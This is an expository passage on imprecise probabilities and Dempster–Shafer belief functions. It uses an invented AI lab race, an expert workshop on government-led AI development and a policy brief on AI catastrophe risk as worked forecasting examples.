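In Walley's version of coherence, a person accepts any bet that is certain to gain money and refuses any that is certain to lose it. If she accepts two bets separately, she also accepts them together, and if she accepts a bet, she accepts it at larger or smaller stakes. Buying and selling prices satisfy these conditions exactly when they are the lowest and highest probabilities in some credal set. This is close to the Dutch book result for single probabilities, but it does not require everyone to have a single price.

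But prices do not fully determine the credal set. In the constant-rate forecasts with ten, twenty and forty outsiders, A was always 1.5 times as likely to win as B. The ranges from those forecasts are 29% to 40% for A and 19% to 27% for B. Someone who saw only the ranges would have to allow for A at 29% and B at 27%, a combination that appears in none of the three forecasts.

### Checking that the ranges fit together

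*Probability Intervals* (de Campos, Huete and Moral, 1994) sets out the conditions that ranges over a list of answers must meet. The lower ends must add up to at most 1 and the upper ends to at least 1, or no probability distribution fits the ranges. In the invented race, these totals are 0.60 and 1.25. If the lower ends added up to 1.05, the forecaster would pay $1.05 for all four tickets and get back $1.

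Each end of each range must also be possible once the other ranges have had their effect. If *l* is an answer's lower end and *u* its upper end, the conditions are:

*u* + the sum of all the other lower ends ≤ 1

*l* + the sum of all the other upper ends ≥ 1

| Answer | Range | Upper end plus the others' lower ends | Lower end plus the others' upper ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30–0.50 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
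| B | 0.15–0.30 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.10–0.20 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| Other | 0.05–0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 |

All the ranges pass. If the forecaster had put Other's upper end at 0.60, that range would have failed, because the lower ends for A, B and C add up to 0.55, which leaves at most 0.45 for Other. She wouldn't be open to a sure loss, but her prices would be inconsistent. She would refuse to sell Other's ticket for less than 60 cents, yet she would be willing to buy the tickets on A, B and C for a total of 55 cents, which has the same result as selling Other's ticket for 45 cents. Lowering the upper end to 0.45 would fix this.

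The range for a group also depends on the ranges of those outside it. The range for "A or B" is 0.55 to 0.80, although adding the ends for A and B gives 0.45 to 0.80. A and B can't both be at their lowest, because that would leave 0.55 for C and Other, which can have at most 0.45 between them. The lowest possible probability for "A or B" is therefore 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The highest is 0.80, because A at 0.50 and B at 0.30 leave 0.20, which C and Other can share at 0.10 each.

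For any group, the rules are:

lower end = the larger of (the sum of the members' lower ends) and (1 − the sum of the non-members' upper ends)

upper end = the smaller of (the sum of the members' upper ends) and (1 − the sum of the non-members' lower ends)

The betting prices lead to the same figures. The forecaster would pay only a total of 45 cents for separate tickets on A and B, but she would also sell tickets on C and Other for a total of 45 cents, which is equivalent to buying "A or B" for 55 cents. The higher figure depends on the limit of 0.25 for Other, and changing or removing that limit would change the bound.

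### How ranges respond to evidence

Ranges can show the difference between the two forecasters who both gave Other 25%. The one who had studied forty technology races might give it 20% to 30%, and the one who had studied none might give it 5% to 60%. But the width of a range doesn't reliably measure how much evidence a forecaster has, because someone with plenty of evidence can still have a wide range if two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other.

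When news arrives, each member of the committee revises their own forecast by Bayes' rule, and the new range runs from the lowest revised figure to the highest. Suppose a start-up publishes a result that is four times as likely if Other is going to win as if A, B or C is. Every member multiplies their odds on Other by four, so the member at 5% moves to 17% and the member at 25% moves to 57%. The range is now higher and about twice as wide.

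A forecaster who starts with *vacuous bounds*, the range from 0 to 1, cannot learn from this news. Her range includes probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, and it still does after she multiplies their odds by four. Walley accepted this as a consequence of claiming to know nothing, but noted that slightly narrower ranges can respond to evidence. With a starting range of 1% to 99%, evidence that is a thousand times as likely if Other wins as if it doesn't would raise the lower end to 91%.

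### A workshop on a US government project

In 2025, the think tank IAPS held a three-hour online workshop on whether the US government or a private company would build *AIR-10*, which *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* defines as a system that speeds up the work of leading AI research teams tenfold. In principle, one could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then asking judges to compare the results without knowing which teams had used the system. If nobody ran that test, a panel of experts would decide whether a system qualified.

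A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model and also acquired the finished model. If a company built AIR-10 and a law then forced it to hand over a copy, the project would count as private.

The eleven participants were six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA and major AI companies. They followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). They first gave forecasts and reasons individually, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. After looking at historical data and discussing their disagreements, they gave final forecasts, which the organisers averaged. The protocol doesn't require the group to agree.

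The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five *reference classes*, groups of past cases that resemble the one in question.

| Reference class | Share that were government-led |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% |
| Ambitious scientific and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Earlier AI developments | 23% |

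AIR-10 belongs in all five classes, so the data could support almost any forecast from 23% to 78%. A tool that gave every class equal weight produced a forecast of 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts because of the data, most of them only slightly.

Participants gave an average probability of 34% that the project would be government-led. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Participants also divided the overall probability among five routes: a government-led consortium of labs (14%), a contract with one company (9%), a government laboratory (4%), nationalisation during the project (4%) and legal compulsion of a company (3%). These add up to 34%, as they should, because the routes exclude each other and cover every kind of government-led project in the definition.

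Participants who gave higher figures cited fear of China and past government projects. Those who gave lower ones argued that officials prefer to leave AI to the private sector, or that AIR-10 could arrive before a slow-moving government had organised anything. The discussion brought them little closer together. Their initial forecasts predicted their final ones very well, and the average width of their intervals rose from 49 points to 50.

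The 34% is the probability that a US government-led project reaches AIR-10 first if AIR-10 first appears in the US by the end of 2035, not the overall probability that the US government will be first in the world. A forecaster who gave that condition a 60% chance would put the probability of a US government-led project being first by 2035 at 0.60 × 0.34, or about 20%.

### What "11% to 61%" means

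It's not obvious what a 90% interval around a probability means, because AIR-10 will appear only once, under one kind of leadership, and nobody will ever observe a "true" figure of 34% or 50%. The organisers asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range that they were 90% confident would contain that forecaster's answer. The published 11% and 61% are the averages of the lower and upper ends of the participants' ranges.

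Under that definition, the interval summarises a *second-order probability*, a probability distribution over probabilities. Suppose one participant thinks there is a 25% chance that the ideal forecaster would say 11%, a 50% chance that she would say 34%, and a 25% chance that she would say 61%. The participant's own probability is then the weighted average:

0.25 × 0.11 + 0.50 × 0.34 + 0.25 × 0.61 = 0.35

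For a single bet, this participant should act like someone who says 35% with no interval. The spread matters only when she can learn more before deciding. If a $1 ticket on a government-led project costs 40 cents, she won't buy it. But if she could hear the ideal forecaster's answer first, she would buy after hearing 61% and expect to gain 21 cents. There is a 25% chance that she hears 61%, so the answer is worth about 5 cents to her. It would be worth nothing to someone who was sure that the ideal forecaster would say 35%.

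One could instead treat 11% and 61% as lower and upper probabilities. A person with those bounds would pay at most 11 cents for the ticket and sell it for no less than 61. The 34% in the middle would have no special status, and there would be no weights for calculating an average. The bounds would also be firmer than those of a 90% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that the answer lies outside it.

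The interval also doesn't measure how much the participants disagreed, though readers may take it that way. Eleven people who all said 34%, with identical intervals of 11% to 61%, would have produced the same published figures. Averaging can also hide the fact that two people's intervals don't overlap. If one person said 0% to 35% and another said 50% to 90%, the average would run from 25% to 62.5%. The workshop's appendix includes an alternative analysis that ignores the personal intervals and calculates uncertainty from the variation between people's central forecasts. Some specialists in expert judgement recommend discarding personal intervals because they doubt that a confidence interval for the probability of a one-off event means very much.

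Levi thought that a set of probabilities represents a divided group better than a single distribution does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a separate argument against averaging, that an average can lose something everyone agrees on. Suppose two people agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their average probability for each event is 1/2, so if the events were still independent, the probability of both happening would be 1/4. But their average probability that both happen is 5/18, so the events are not independent in the averaged forecast.

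These readings lead to different decisions about a $1 ticket on the project at 25 cents.

| Reading of 11% to 61% | Would one buy at 25 cents? |
|---|---|
| Second-order probability with an average of 35% | Yes, for an expected gain of 10 cents |
| Lower and upper probabilities | No, because 11 cents is the most one would pay |
| Spread between people | It depends on the person, though the averages of both groups are above 25% |

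The workshop mainly recommended that policymakers prepare for both government-led and private projects. That seems sensible, but the interval adds little to the case for it, because an exact probability of 34% would also make both outcomes likely enough to prepare for.

A sceptic might also object that the bounds are themselves too exact. If the evidence doesn't support a probability of exactly 34%, it's hard to see how it supports a lower bound of exactly 11%. One could give a range for each bound, then a range for each end of those ranges, and so on with no natural stopping place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that any model of belief is a simplification and should be only as complicated as its purpose requires.

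### Elga's case for single probabilities

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that ranges cause trouble when people have to act on them. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), he argues that a perfectly rational person would always have single, or "sharp", probabilities. His argument uses two bets, which here are about whether the project that builds AIR-10 is government-led. Both bets are void if AIR-10 does not first appear in the US by 2035.

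| | Government-led | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *for* a government project | +$15 | −$10 |
| Bet *against* a government project | −$10 | +$15 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

The argument has four premises.

1. Someone learns that she will get an offer of the bet against and, immediately after deciding on it, an offer of the bet for. She cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and doesn't change her opinion about the project in between.
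2. If she is perfectly rational, she will accept at least one bet. Refusing both leaves her $5 worse off than accepting both, whoever leads the project.
3. If ranges are rational, there must be a reasonable rule for choosing with them. The rule has to forbid refusing both bets, and it has to leave some choices open, since otherwise a range would be no different from a single number.
4. No reasonable rule does both.

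Elga concludes that ranges are not rational. Someone with a single probability always has reason to accept at least one of the bets, because the bet for has a positive expected value if the probability of a government-led project is above 40%, and the bet against does if the probability is below 60%. At 34%, the bet against has an expected value of $6.50 and the bet for has an expected value of −$1.50, so she accepts only the bet against.

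The bet for amounts to buying a $25 ticket on the project for $10, or 40 cents per dollar. The bet against amounts to selling the same ticket for $15, or 60 cents per dollar. A cautious person with bounds of 11% and 61% buys at 11 cents or less and sells at 61 or more, so she refuses both and gives up a certain $5. (With an upper bound of 59% she would have accepted the bet against, but Elga notes that one can design a similar pair of bets for any range.)

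Most of Elga's paper defends the fourth premise by rejecting possible rules. Under the *midpoint rule*, people bet as if their probability were in the middle of the range, here 36%. She would then accept the bet against. But Elga thinks that if her evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it's equally strange for it to support an exact price of 36 cents. The rule also fails in the invented race, where the midpoints of 0.40, 0.225, 0.15 and 0.15 add up to 0.925, so a bookmaker could buy all four tickets from her for 92.5 cents and collect $1.

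Another proposal is that making a choice narrows her range of probabilities. If she refuses the bet against, she drops every probability that would have favoured it. That leaves only 60% to 61%, so she then accepts the bet for. Elga objects that she has learned nothing about the government, since turning down a bet is not evidence about who will build AIR-10.

She could instead refuse the bet against while planning to accept the bet for, or she could judge that refusing both in sequence is irrational even though refusing either one alone is acceptable. Elga gives a similar answer to both ideas. Another person might have the same beliefs but be offered only the bet for. Accepting or refusing it has the same financial consequences for both people, and money is all they care about. Elga therefore thinks rationality cannot require one of them to accept while leaving the other free to refuse.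 Defenders of *resolute choice* disagree, because people who keep to their plans can end up better off by their own standards than people who reconsider at every step.

### Decision rules that avoid the loss

Two well-known rules for choosing with ranges give different results depending on whether she considers one bet at a time or the whole series. The table shows the expected value of each plan at three probabilities of a government-led project. Each plan's expected value changes steadily with the probability, so its lowest value is always at one end of the range.

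| Plan | At 11% | At 34% | At 61% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the bet against | $12.25 | $6.50 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Accept only the bet for | −$7.25 | −$1.50 | $5.25 | −$7.25 |
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

*Maximin expected value* means choosing the option whose lowest expected value, across all the probabilities in the credal set, is highest. If she applies this rule to each bet separately, she refuses both, because their lowest expected values are −$0.25 and −$7.25, and refusing gives her $0. But she knows the second offer is coming. If she accepts the first bet (against), she will also accept the second (for), because that replaces a possible expected loss with a certain $5. If she refuses the first, she will refuse the second too and get $0. Her first decision is therefore between $5 and $0, so she accepts both bets.

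Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded this point, crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. His original paper had listed maximin among the rules that could permit someone to refuse both bets, but he now agreed that his argument does not work against a person who foresees her own choices.

Maximin also explains a common pair of preferences that single probabilities can't. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. Under maximin the choices are consistent because red has a probability of 1/3 while blue's could be zero, and "blue or yellow"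 has a probability of 2/3 while that of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3.

However, the rule can lead people to pay to avoid information. Suppose someone puts the probability that the project was government-led between 11% and 61%, and can choose between 45 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. She prefers the ticket, which is worth 50 cents. An insider who knows whether the project was government-led, and has seen the coin, offers to tell her before she chooses. He will tell the truth if the coin landed heads and lie if it landed tails. If he answers "government-led", the coin landed heads only if the project was government-led, so her probability of heads becomes 11% to 61%. If he answers "private", it becomes 39% to 89%. In both cases the lowest value of the ticket is below 45 cents, so under maximin she takes the money. She can foresee that hearing the answer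 will leave her with 45 cents instead of a ticket worth 50, so she would pay up to 5 cents not to hear it.

Someone with a single probability of 34% would welcome the insider's answer. She would take the 45 cents after "government-led" and keep the ticket, now worth 66 cents, after "private". The two answers are equally likely, so she expects 55.5 cents. Philosophers call it *dilation* when a precise probability, such as 50% for heads, spreads into a range whatever someone learns.

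Levi proposed a more permissive rule. An option is *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the credal set, and Levi allowed people to choose only among such options, sometimes with further conditions. If she considers the bets separately, she may refuse the bet against, because refusing it is best at 60.5%, and also the bet for, because refusing it is best at 20%. She relies on a different probability each time. If she chooses among the four plans in advance, refusing both is not E-admissible, because accepting both is $5 better at every probability. The other three plans are E-admissible. Levi recognised that his rule could let people refuse both bets when they decide on them one at a time, and he accepted this because he saw no reason why someone without a settled probability should have to rely on the same one in every decision.

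Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also reject Elga's second premise as too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard rules that merely permit refusing both bets as legitimate, and argue that the rule that saves maximin has counterintuitive results elsewhere. Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, defends a rule for sets of probabilities that forbids refusing both. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that solves Elga's puzzle, but constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to avoid.

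Elga's original argument therefore doesn't prove that no rule can work, though its defenders can still argue that every rule has an unacceptable consequence. Someone using maximin may pay to avoid information, and someone applying Levi's rule one bet at a time may turn down free money. Whether either is worse than relying on an unsupported single number is a matter of judgement. The question probably matters less for a forecaster reporting on an AI race than for one betting on it, since the one reporting can publish a range to show what her evidence supports and still choose a single number when she has to act.

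Even if Elga is right, his view allows two rational people with the same evidence to have different sharp probabilities. One workshop participant could rationally say 28% and another 40%. An official who received only one of those forecasts would not know that the other was equally reasonable.

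## Belief functions: evidence that supports a group of actors

Belief functions let a forecaster assign support to a group of labs without dividing it among them. The American statistician Arthur Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) supplied the mathematics by showing how probabilities for the answers to one question carry over to sets of answers to another. Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) turned this into a general theory of evidence, which many people now call Dempster–Shafer theory.

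### Mass, Belief and Plausibility

Suppose a leaked document describes a method that is certain to get its owner to the milestone first, but does not name the owner. The forecaster thinks the document probably came from lab A or lab B. It may also have come from a contractor who works only for those two labs, in which case the method could belong to either. Or it may be a forgery, which would be no evidence about the race.

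| Origin of the document | Probability | What it implies about the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 0.35 | A |
| Lab B | 0.15 | B |
| The contractor | 0.25 | A or B |
| A forger | 0.25 | A, B, C or Other |

Each probability becomes a *mass*, a share of the evidence assigned to a set of answers without being divided among them. Masses can't be negative, they add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. She puts 0.25 on "A or B" rather than 0.125 on each lab because she has no information about which client owns the method. The 0.25 on the whole frame represents ignorance.

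Two totals summarise the support for any answer or group of answers. *Belief* is the total mass that implies it, and *Plausibility* is the total mass that is compatible with it. In symbols, with *m* for mass:

Bel(S) = the sum of m(T) over every set T that lies entirely inside S

Pl(S) = the sum of m(T) over every set T that has at least one answer in common with S

Only the first row implies that lab A wins, so A's Belief is 0.35. The first, third and fourth rows are compatible with A winning, so its Plausibility is 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.85.

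| Answer | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 |
| Other | 0 | 0.25 |
| A or B | 0.75 | 1 |
| Anyone except A | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The Plausibility of an answer is 1 minus the Belief that it is false. For example, A's Plausibility of 0.85 is 1 minus the Belief of 0.15 in "anyone except A".

Beliefs don't add up as probabilities do. A has a Belief of 0.35 and B has 0.15, but "A or B" has 0.75, because the contractor's 0.25 supports the pair but neither lab individually. The Beliefs for A and "anyone except A" add up to 0.50, although one of them must be true. A low Belief can therefore mean that there is strong evidence against an answer or little evidence of any kind. Lab C has a Belief of zero but a Plausibility of 0.25, so the forecaster hasn't ruled it out.

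### When Belief and Plausibility are bounds on a probability

In the document example, "0.35 to 0.85" can be read as a range for the probability that A wins if the four probabilities in the table already take account of everything the forecaster knows. Her probability for A must be at least 0.35, since A is certain to win if the document came from A, and at most 0.85, since A is certain to lose if it came from B. The masses then describe a credal set, which contains every forecast she could reach by dividing each mass among the members of the set it is assigned to.

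Shafer (2013), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a man, Fred, who tells the truth as he knows it 80% of the time and otherwise says whatever comes into his head. Fred says that the streets are slippery. His statement puts a mass of 0.80 on "slippery" and 0.20 on "slippery or not", so "slippery" has a Belief of 0.80 and a Plausibility of 1. "Not slippery" has a Belief of zero, because a careless remark is no evidence that the streets are dry.

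A Bayesian needs two more numbers. One is *p*, the probability before Fred spoke that the streets were slippery, and the other is *q*, the chance that a careless remark of his happens to be accurate. The probability after the announcement is:

(0.8*p* + 0.2*pq*) / (0.8*p* + 0.2*pq* + 0.2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

With *p* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.50, this comes to 0.50, below the Belief of 0.80. Because the claim is unlikely, Fred is more likely to have been careless, and the chance that he was truthful falls from 80% to 44%. The same would happen if a usually reliable insider named an obscure start-up as the winner of an AI race, so a Belief of 0.80 in the start-up would not make a ticket that pays $1 if it wins a good buy at 79 cents.

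Shafer agrees that the Bayesian calculation is better when there is good evidence for *p* and *q*. But he finds the belief function more convincing when the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for the 80%, and he denies that the formula still gives the "correct" probability when nobody can supply the two numbers. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, he explains why Belief is not a lower bound on the probability of an answer A: "There is no P(A)." He thinks the evidence concerns the witness's reliability and does not define a probability for what she describes.

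Smets (2013), in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, separates three readings of the same mathematics. In the first, Belief is the lowest probability that any distribution in a set gives an outcome. In the theory of *hints*, which keeps Dempster's original structure, probabilities attach to different interpretations of the evidence, each of which narrows down the answer. Smets's own *transferable belief model* treats masses as the strength of someone's opinion, with no underlying probabilities. He blames most of the errors in the literature on confusion between these readings. A published Belief of 0.35 for lab A means a probability of at least 35% only under the first reading.

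### Dempster's rule

The theory's main tool is Dempster's rule, which combines independent bodies of evidence. Suppose the forecaster also sees a report that only labs B and C have secured the electricity needed to reach the milestone. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the report is sound and a 60% chance that it is worthless. She therefore assigns a mass of 0.40 to "B or C" and 0.60 to the whole frame. Dempster's rule combines the report with the document in four steps.

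1. Pair each set from one body of evidence with each set from the other, and multiply their masses.
2. Give each product to the answers that the two sets have in common.
3. Add up the products of pairs that have no answer in common. This total is the *conflict*, written K.
4. Discard the conflict and divide all the other masses by 1 − K, so that they add up to 1 again.

| Document | Report is sound: "B or C" (0.40) | Report is worthless: whole frame (0.60) |
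|---|---|---|
| A (0.35) | Conflict, 0.14 | A, 0.21 |
| B (0.15) | B, 0.06 | B, 0.09 |
| A or B (0.25) | B, 0.10 | A or B, 0.15 |
| Whole frame (0.25) | B or C, 0.10 | Whole frame, 0.15 |

The document can't have come from A if the report is also sound, because A would then be certain to win and yet lack the electricity it needed. The rule removes that combination and divides the remaining masses by 0.86, their total. Lab B's mass is (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.10) / 0.86 = 0.29, and A's is 0.21 / 0.86 = 0.24.

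| Answer | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35–0.85 | 0.24–0.59 |
| B | 0.15–0.65 | 0.29–0.76 |
| C | 0–0.25 | 0–0.29 |
| Other | 0–0.25 | 0–0.17 |

B overtakes A, partly because B is the only lab in both "A or B" and "B or C". "Other" becomes less plausible, although neither source mentions it, because evidence for a group of listed labs is also evidence against everyone outside it.

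The forecaster can combine her evidence in any order, but the pieces must be independent. If two newspaper reports each justify a Belief of 0.60 in lab A, the rule gives a combined Belief of 1 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.84. If both reports relied on the same leaker, she has only one piece of evidence, and her Belief should stay at 0.60.

Shafer shows how to combine two pieces of evidence that are partly dependent. Fred says the streets are slippery, but a thermometer that has a 99% chance of working shows a temperature at which traffic would keep ice from forming. If Fred's carefulness and the thermometer's condition are independent, "slippery" gets a Belief of 0.04 and "not slippery" gets 0.95. But suppose Fred knows when the thermometer is broken and is 90% likely to speak carelessly when it is. The forecaster then has to use joint probabilities that reflect this dependence instead of multiplying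 the separate probabilities, and the Belief in "slippery" falls to 0.005.

### Zadeh's objection

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. In the invented race, suppose one expert gives A a mass of 0.99 and Other 0.01. A second gives B 0.99 and Other 0.01. Nearly all the products are conflicts:

A and B: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

A and Other: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

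Other and B: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

The conflict is 0.9999 because the two experts' assignments overlap only on Other, where their product is 0.0001. Dividing that product by 1 − 0.9999 raises it to 1, so the rule assigns certainty to a win by an unlisted actor, which both experts thought very unlikely.

The certainty about Other, a catch-all, can come entirely from two different possibilities sharing a label. One expert might have meant a French start-up and the other an Indian government laboratory. If the list had named them separately, the experts would have had no possibility in common, the conflict would have been exactly 1, and the rule would have required division by zero.

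One defence of the rule is that its result follows from the experts' numbers. The first expert gave B no mass, which means that B cannot win, and the second gave A none. If both are right, only Other can win. Multiplying ordinary probabilities has the same result, because A gets 0.99 × 0, B gets 0 × 0.99 and Other gets 0.01 × 0.01, which becomes 1 after rescaling. Dempster's rule is the same as this calculation when all the mass is on single answers. If each expert moved 0.001 from their own favourite to the other expert's, Other would get only about 5%.

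So the problem comes partly from the zeros, and belief functions do no worse here than probabilities. That reply is fair, but someone who adopted belief functions to handle disagreement might have hoped they would do better than probabilities.

Dempster's rule can give a sensible result even when conflict is high. In the example with Fred and the thermometer, the conflict is 0.79, but each source leaves some mass for the possibility that it is worthless. *Discounting* adds this possibility to Zadeh's example. It multiplies every mass from a source by that source's reliability and moves the remainder to the whole frame. With a 10% discount, the first expert's masses become 0.891 on A, 0.009 on Other and 0.10 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives A and B a Belief of 0.47 each and Other about 0.01. Even a 1% discount lowers Other's Belief from 1 to 0.015.

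*Yager's rule*, named after Ronald Yager, differs from Dempster's only in the last step, where it moves the conflict to the whole frame instead of discarding it. Here that leaves 0.0001 on Other and 0.9999 on ignorance. This is more cautious, but it also makes lab C almost completely plausible, although both experts had given it nothing. The order of combination can also matter. Suppose one expert is certain of A and two are certain of B. Combining the opinion for A with one of those for B gives total ignorance, and adding the other opinion for B then gives certainty in B. Combining the two opinions for B first and then adding the one for A gives total ignorance.

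*Reasoning with random sets* (Cuzzolin, 2024) also describes a *disjunctive* rule, which assigns each product to the union of the two sets. This suits a forecaster who thinks that at least one expert is right but doesn't know which. The product of A and B, 0.9801, goes to "A or B".

| Method | A | B | C | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dempster's rule after a 10% discount | 0.47–0.52 | 0.47–0.52 | 0–0.05 | 0.01–0.06 |
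| Yager's rule | 0–0.9999 | 0–0.9999 | 0–0.9999 | 0.0001–1 |
| Disjunctive rule | 0–0.99 | 0–0.99 | 0 | 0.0001–0.02 |

The disjunctive rule seems to describe this disagreement best, since it keeps the experts' shared view that A or B will probably win. It would be a poor choice for two reliable witnesses who each knew part of the truth, because it would combine "A or B" and "B or C" into "A, B or C" instead of B. Cuzzolin notes that specialists still disagree about how to combine evidence, because the choice depends on how reliable and independent the sources are, which is hard to find out. Shafer accepted that very high conflict is a sign of trouble but thought no fixed limit could be set, since conflict also grows as a forecaster combines more evidence.

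### The CSET brief on AI catastrophe

Lohn (2026) argues for using these methods in AI policy in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief published in May 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance, and that asking for a single probability hides this. The brief is about whether a catastrophe will happen, not who will win a race. Lohn wrote that he had yet to see Belief and Plausibility explored for AI risk.

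His main example is a six-sided die. One side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, since only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, since the three unseen sides could also have stars. Someone who judged by the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3.

Lohn writes such opinions as triplets [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, I is ignorance, and the three add up to 1. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. C is the Belief in the event, and C + I is its Plausibility.

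A single probability could correspond to many triplets. Lohn's example is a 25% estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, from a group of people concerned about AI risk. It could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which gives extinction a Plausibility of 0.25. It could also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from someone who has almost no evidence either way, which gives extinction a Plausibility of 0.997. A group of sceptics had put the probability at 0.1%, 250 times lower. Lohn shows that the two groups could have the same Belief in extinction, 0.0005, and differ only in their evidence against it and their ignorance. He doesn't claim that they do, because nobody asked them the questions needed to find out.

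He then combines the judgments of two hypothetical experts, who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The result depends on how each expert assigns the remaining 85% or 80%.

| Treatment of the remainder | Method | Combined triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty against | Dempster | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | 0.042 | 0.042 |
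| All certainty against | Yager | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty against, each expert 30% reliable | Dempster | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty against, each expert 30% reliable | Yager | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty against, each expert 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The conflict in the second and third rows is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule removes this conflict, while Yager's rule assigns it to ignorance. A reliability of 30% means a 70% discount, so the experts' triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The conflict then falls below 0.03, so the choice between the two rules makes little difference.

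*Logarithmic pooling* is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. For two experts with equal weights, it takes the square root of the product of their masses for each set, then rescales the results. The pooled masses stay close to the experts' own figures because the method doesn't count two readings of one report as two reports. In Zadeh's example, it would still assign all the mass to Other, because the square root of 0.99 × 0 is zero.

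In the second row, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and Dempster's rule combines these into about 4%. Lohn explains that each expert has given independent evidence against a catastrophe, and that Bayes' theorem produces the same figure. This holds only if both experts started from even odds. If they both started from an estimate of 5%, each would have found evidence *for* a catastrophe, and combining their evidence would give about 46%. An analyst who used Dempster's rule without asking about the experts' starting points could move the forecast in the wrong direction.

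The brief also has a formula for turning a triplet into a probability:

p = C / (C + N)

This formula gives 1/3 for the die because it ignores the unseen sides, which amounts to assuming that they have stars as often as the visible ones. A footnote in the brief describes ignorance as effectively a uniform prior of 0.5, but dividing the ignorance equally between "star" and "no star" gives 1/6 + 1/2 × 3/6 = 5/12, or 42%, instead. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the formula gives 25% and equal division gives 49.9%.

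The formula works worst when there is no evidence against something. It turns an expert's triplet of [0.15, 0, 0.85] into a probability of 0.15 / 0.15 = 1, even though the expert is mostly ignorant. Dividing the uncommitted 0.85 equally would give 0.575. With no evidence on either side, the formula requires dividing zero by zero.

A question about catastrophe also has a simpler frame than a race between labs. A catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so there are no unlisted answers, and a triplet of numbers is enough to describe the evidence. In a frame of four actors, fifteen sets could receive mass, and writing a separate triplet for each actor would lose the information about groups. With the masses from the leaked document, lab A's triplet is [0.35, 0.15, 0.50] and B's is [0.15, 0.35, 0.50]. Lohn's formula would give A 70%, B 30%, and C and Other nothing, even though there is a 25%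 chance that the document is a forgery, in which case any of the four could win.

Lohn acknowledges that different combination rules can give strange and varied results, that no rule is always best, and that experts who rate the strength of evidence are still trying to quantify something nobody knows. Their answers might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than the truth of what the expert says. Lohn hopes there will never be enough catastrophes to compare the accuracy of the two methods.

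He recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability of a disaster, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Those questions would be useful for an AI race too, where one could also ask which evidence supports a group without distinguishing between its members.

### Turning masses into betting probabilities

Someone who has to bet on the race needs a way to get from masses to a decision. Smets distinguishes a *credal* level, at which people hold beliefs and represent them with masses, from a *pignistic* level, at which they act on probabilities. (*Pignus* is Latin for a stake or wager.) His *pignistic transform* divides each mass equally among the answers in its set. If there is no mass on the empty set, the betting probability of an answer *x* is:

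BetP(x) = the sum of m(S) / (number of answers in S), over every set S that contains x

With the leaked document, A gets all of its own 0.35, half of the 0.25 on "A or B", and a quarter of the 0.25 on the whole frame:

0.35 + 0.25/2 + 0.25/4 = 0.54

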